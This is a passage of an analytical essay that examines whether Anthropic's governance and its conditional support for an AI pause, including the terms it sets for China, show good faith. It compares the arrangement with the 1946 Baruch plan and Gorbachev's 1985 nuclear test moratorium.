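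Karpf raises a different suspicion, pointing out that Anthropic was winning when it called on everyone to slow down. A slowdown that binds all companies equally would tend to keep them in the same order. But a leader has the most to lose if rivals ignore the rules, and Amodei is asking Congress to let a federal agency block his own company's models. If Congress agreed, the law would bind Anthropic much more tightly than any promise it has made. Until then, Anthropic gives up little by supporting the law.

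### Who could stop a winning company

Anthropic's governance is a better test of its good faith than its delays, because it could still matter after the company had won the race. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes it from the company's October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects most of the board. On almost every other matter, one special share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven founders hold that share through their own company, which leaves public shareholders with almost no power.

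The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The pledge gives up a large amount of money, so it is good evidence that they are not in it to get rich. It is little evidence of whether they want control, which is what matters in a race winner. Someone who sincerely believed the world needed them in charge and someone who simply enjoyed power would both give up the money and keep the vote.

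A good reason for founder control is that ordinary shareholders might punish a chief executive who held back a profitable model. The special share protects Amodei if he does that, but it protects him equally if he releases one recklessly.

The trust is the main check. Trustees who do not own shares have less reason to put profit first, and a board they elected could dismiss the chief executive. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If that rule survived the listing, the founders' share would let them block such a change and give them most of the votes needed to make one.

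Formal power may not be enough either. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it reversed itself within days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if they tried to remove a popular founder. If the company's AI did most of the work, the trustees might instead find that nobody needed to obey them.

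Founder control at Anthropic ends once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. That limit depends on retirements and deaths, not on how powerful the company becomes. The founders could commit to limiting their power much more convincingly by agreeing that their special share would lapse if independent assessors judged that Anthropic had a lead nobody could close. People who wanted only a good outcome would give up less by agreeing to that than people who wanted to rule.

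Anthropic's rivals offer no stronger evidence of good faith. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and answers to no trust comparable to Anthropic's. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, but many of the same people sit on both boards.

### The conditions for China

Anthropic has made its support for a pause conditional on others, including China, stopping too. In June 2026 it supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms, and it cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model (Fortune, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In December Amodei said that he would back a pause if it included a verifiable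 freeze in China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

Short of a full agreement, Amodei thinks American companies should slow down only as far as they can without letting Chinese projects overtake them. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, lists the other half of the plan, which is to deny China advanced chips and the machines to make them, stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, and tighten security at American laboratories. If governments do this well, Amodei expects it to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

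*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who finds it contradictory to ask China for cooperation while trying to hold it back. The two aims can be consistent, since countries often bargain from strength. But from Beijing's point of view, the plan put forward by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, contains no sacrifice. Export controls cost Nvidia sales but cost Anthropic nothing, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

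The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of trade restrictions to press for limits on both sides. Lifland wants American developers to make a concession first by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious. They would then negotiate hard, and resume as slowly as they safely can if China seems determined to race.

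### What the United States offered in 1946

In 1946, the United States made a generous offer while it held a commanding lead. On 14 June, when no other country had an atomic bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect all countries for secret activity. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew.

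No state had ever proposed to give up an advantage like the American monopoly on atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and accept limits on its own atomic work while the Americans still had their bombs, and Washington would have had a large say in when the system was ready for the United States to give them up. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. American allies and clients dominated the United Nations, so Soviet leaders expected the proposed international authority and the punishments to serve Washington. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

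Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with his own plan. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy its stocks within three months, and the details of inspection would come later. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Each government had proposed a rule that sounded fair but required the other to give something up first.

At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

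Baruch's offer may have been sincere, since many of the officials and scientists behind it feared an arms race and wanted to prevent one. But a United States that wanted to keep its monopoly for as long as possible could have made the same offer, so Soviet leaders could learn little from it about American intentions. They would have learned more if the United States had stopped producing bombs during the talks or cancelled the Bikini tests.

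Stalin might have refused even a better offer. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt he would have accepted any plan that let foreign inspectors roam the Soviet Union. So his refusal does not prove that the American terms were unfair, just as a Chinese refusal today would not prove that Amodei's were.

The parallel is loose, since the American lead in AI is only months long and private companies hold it. But the order of concessions raises the same difficulty. Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead while the parties negotiate, as Baruch's did. Beijing's proposals resemble Gromyko's. The leader would give up the most by sharing technology openly and ending export controls, while China would give up nothing by hosting a world AI organisation in Shanghai. Beijing could make a more convincing offer by letting foreign assessors into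 DeepSeek or Alibaba before asking for anything in return.

Washington could also give something up to show good faith. If American models are six to 12 months ahead, a two-month pause by all the leading American developers would cut that lead by a sixth to a third. That is enough for Beijing to notice, and the United States would still be ahead if Beijing did nothing in return.

Beijing might still dismiss an American pause in AI. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and had little need for more. Gorbachev held off for about 18 months while American tests continued, then resumed testing. A pause in AI would invite the same objection unless Chinese observers, or inspectors they trusted, could confirm that the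 developers had given up work they would otherwise have done.
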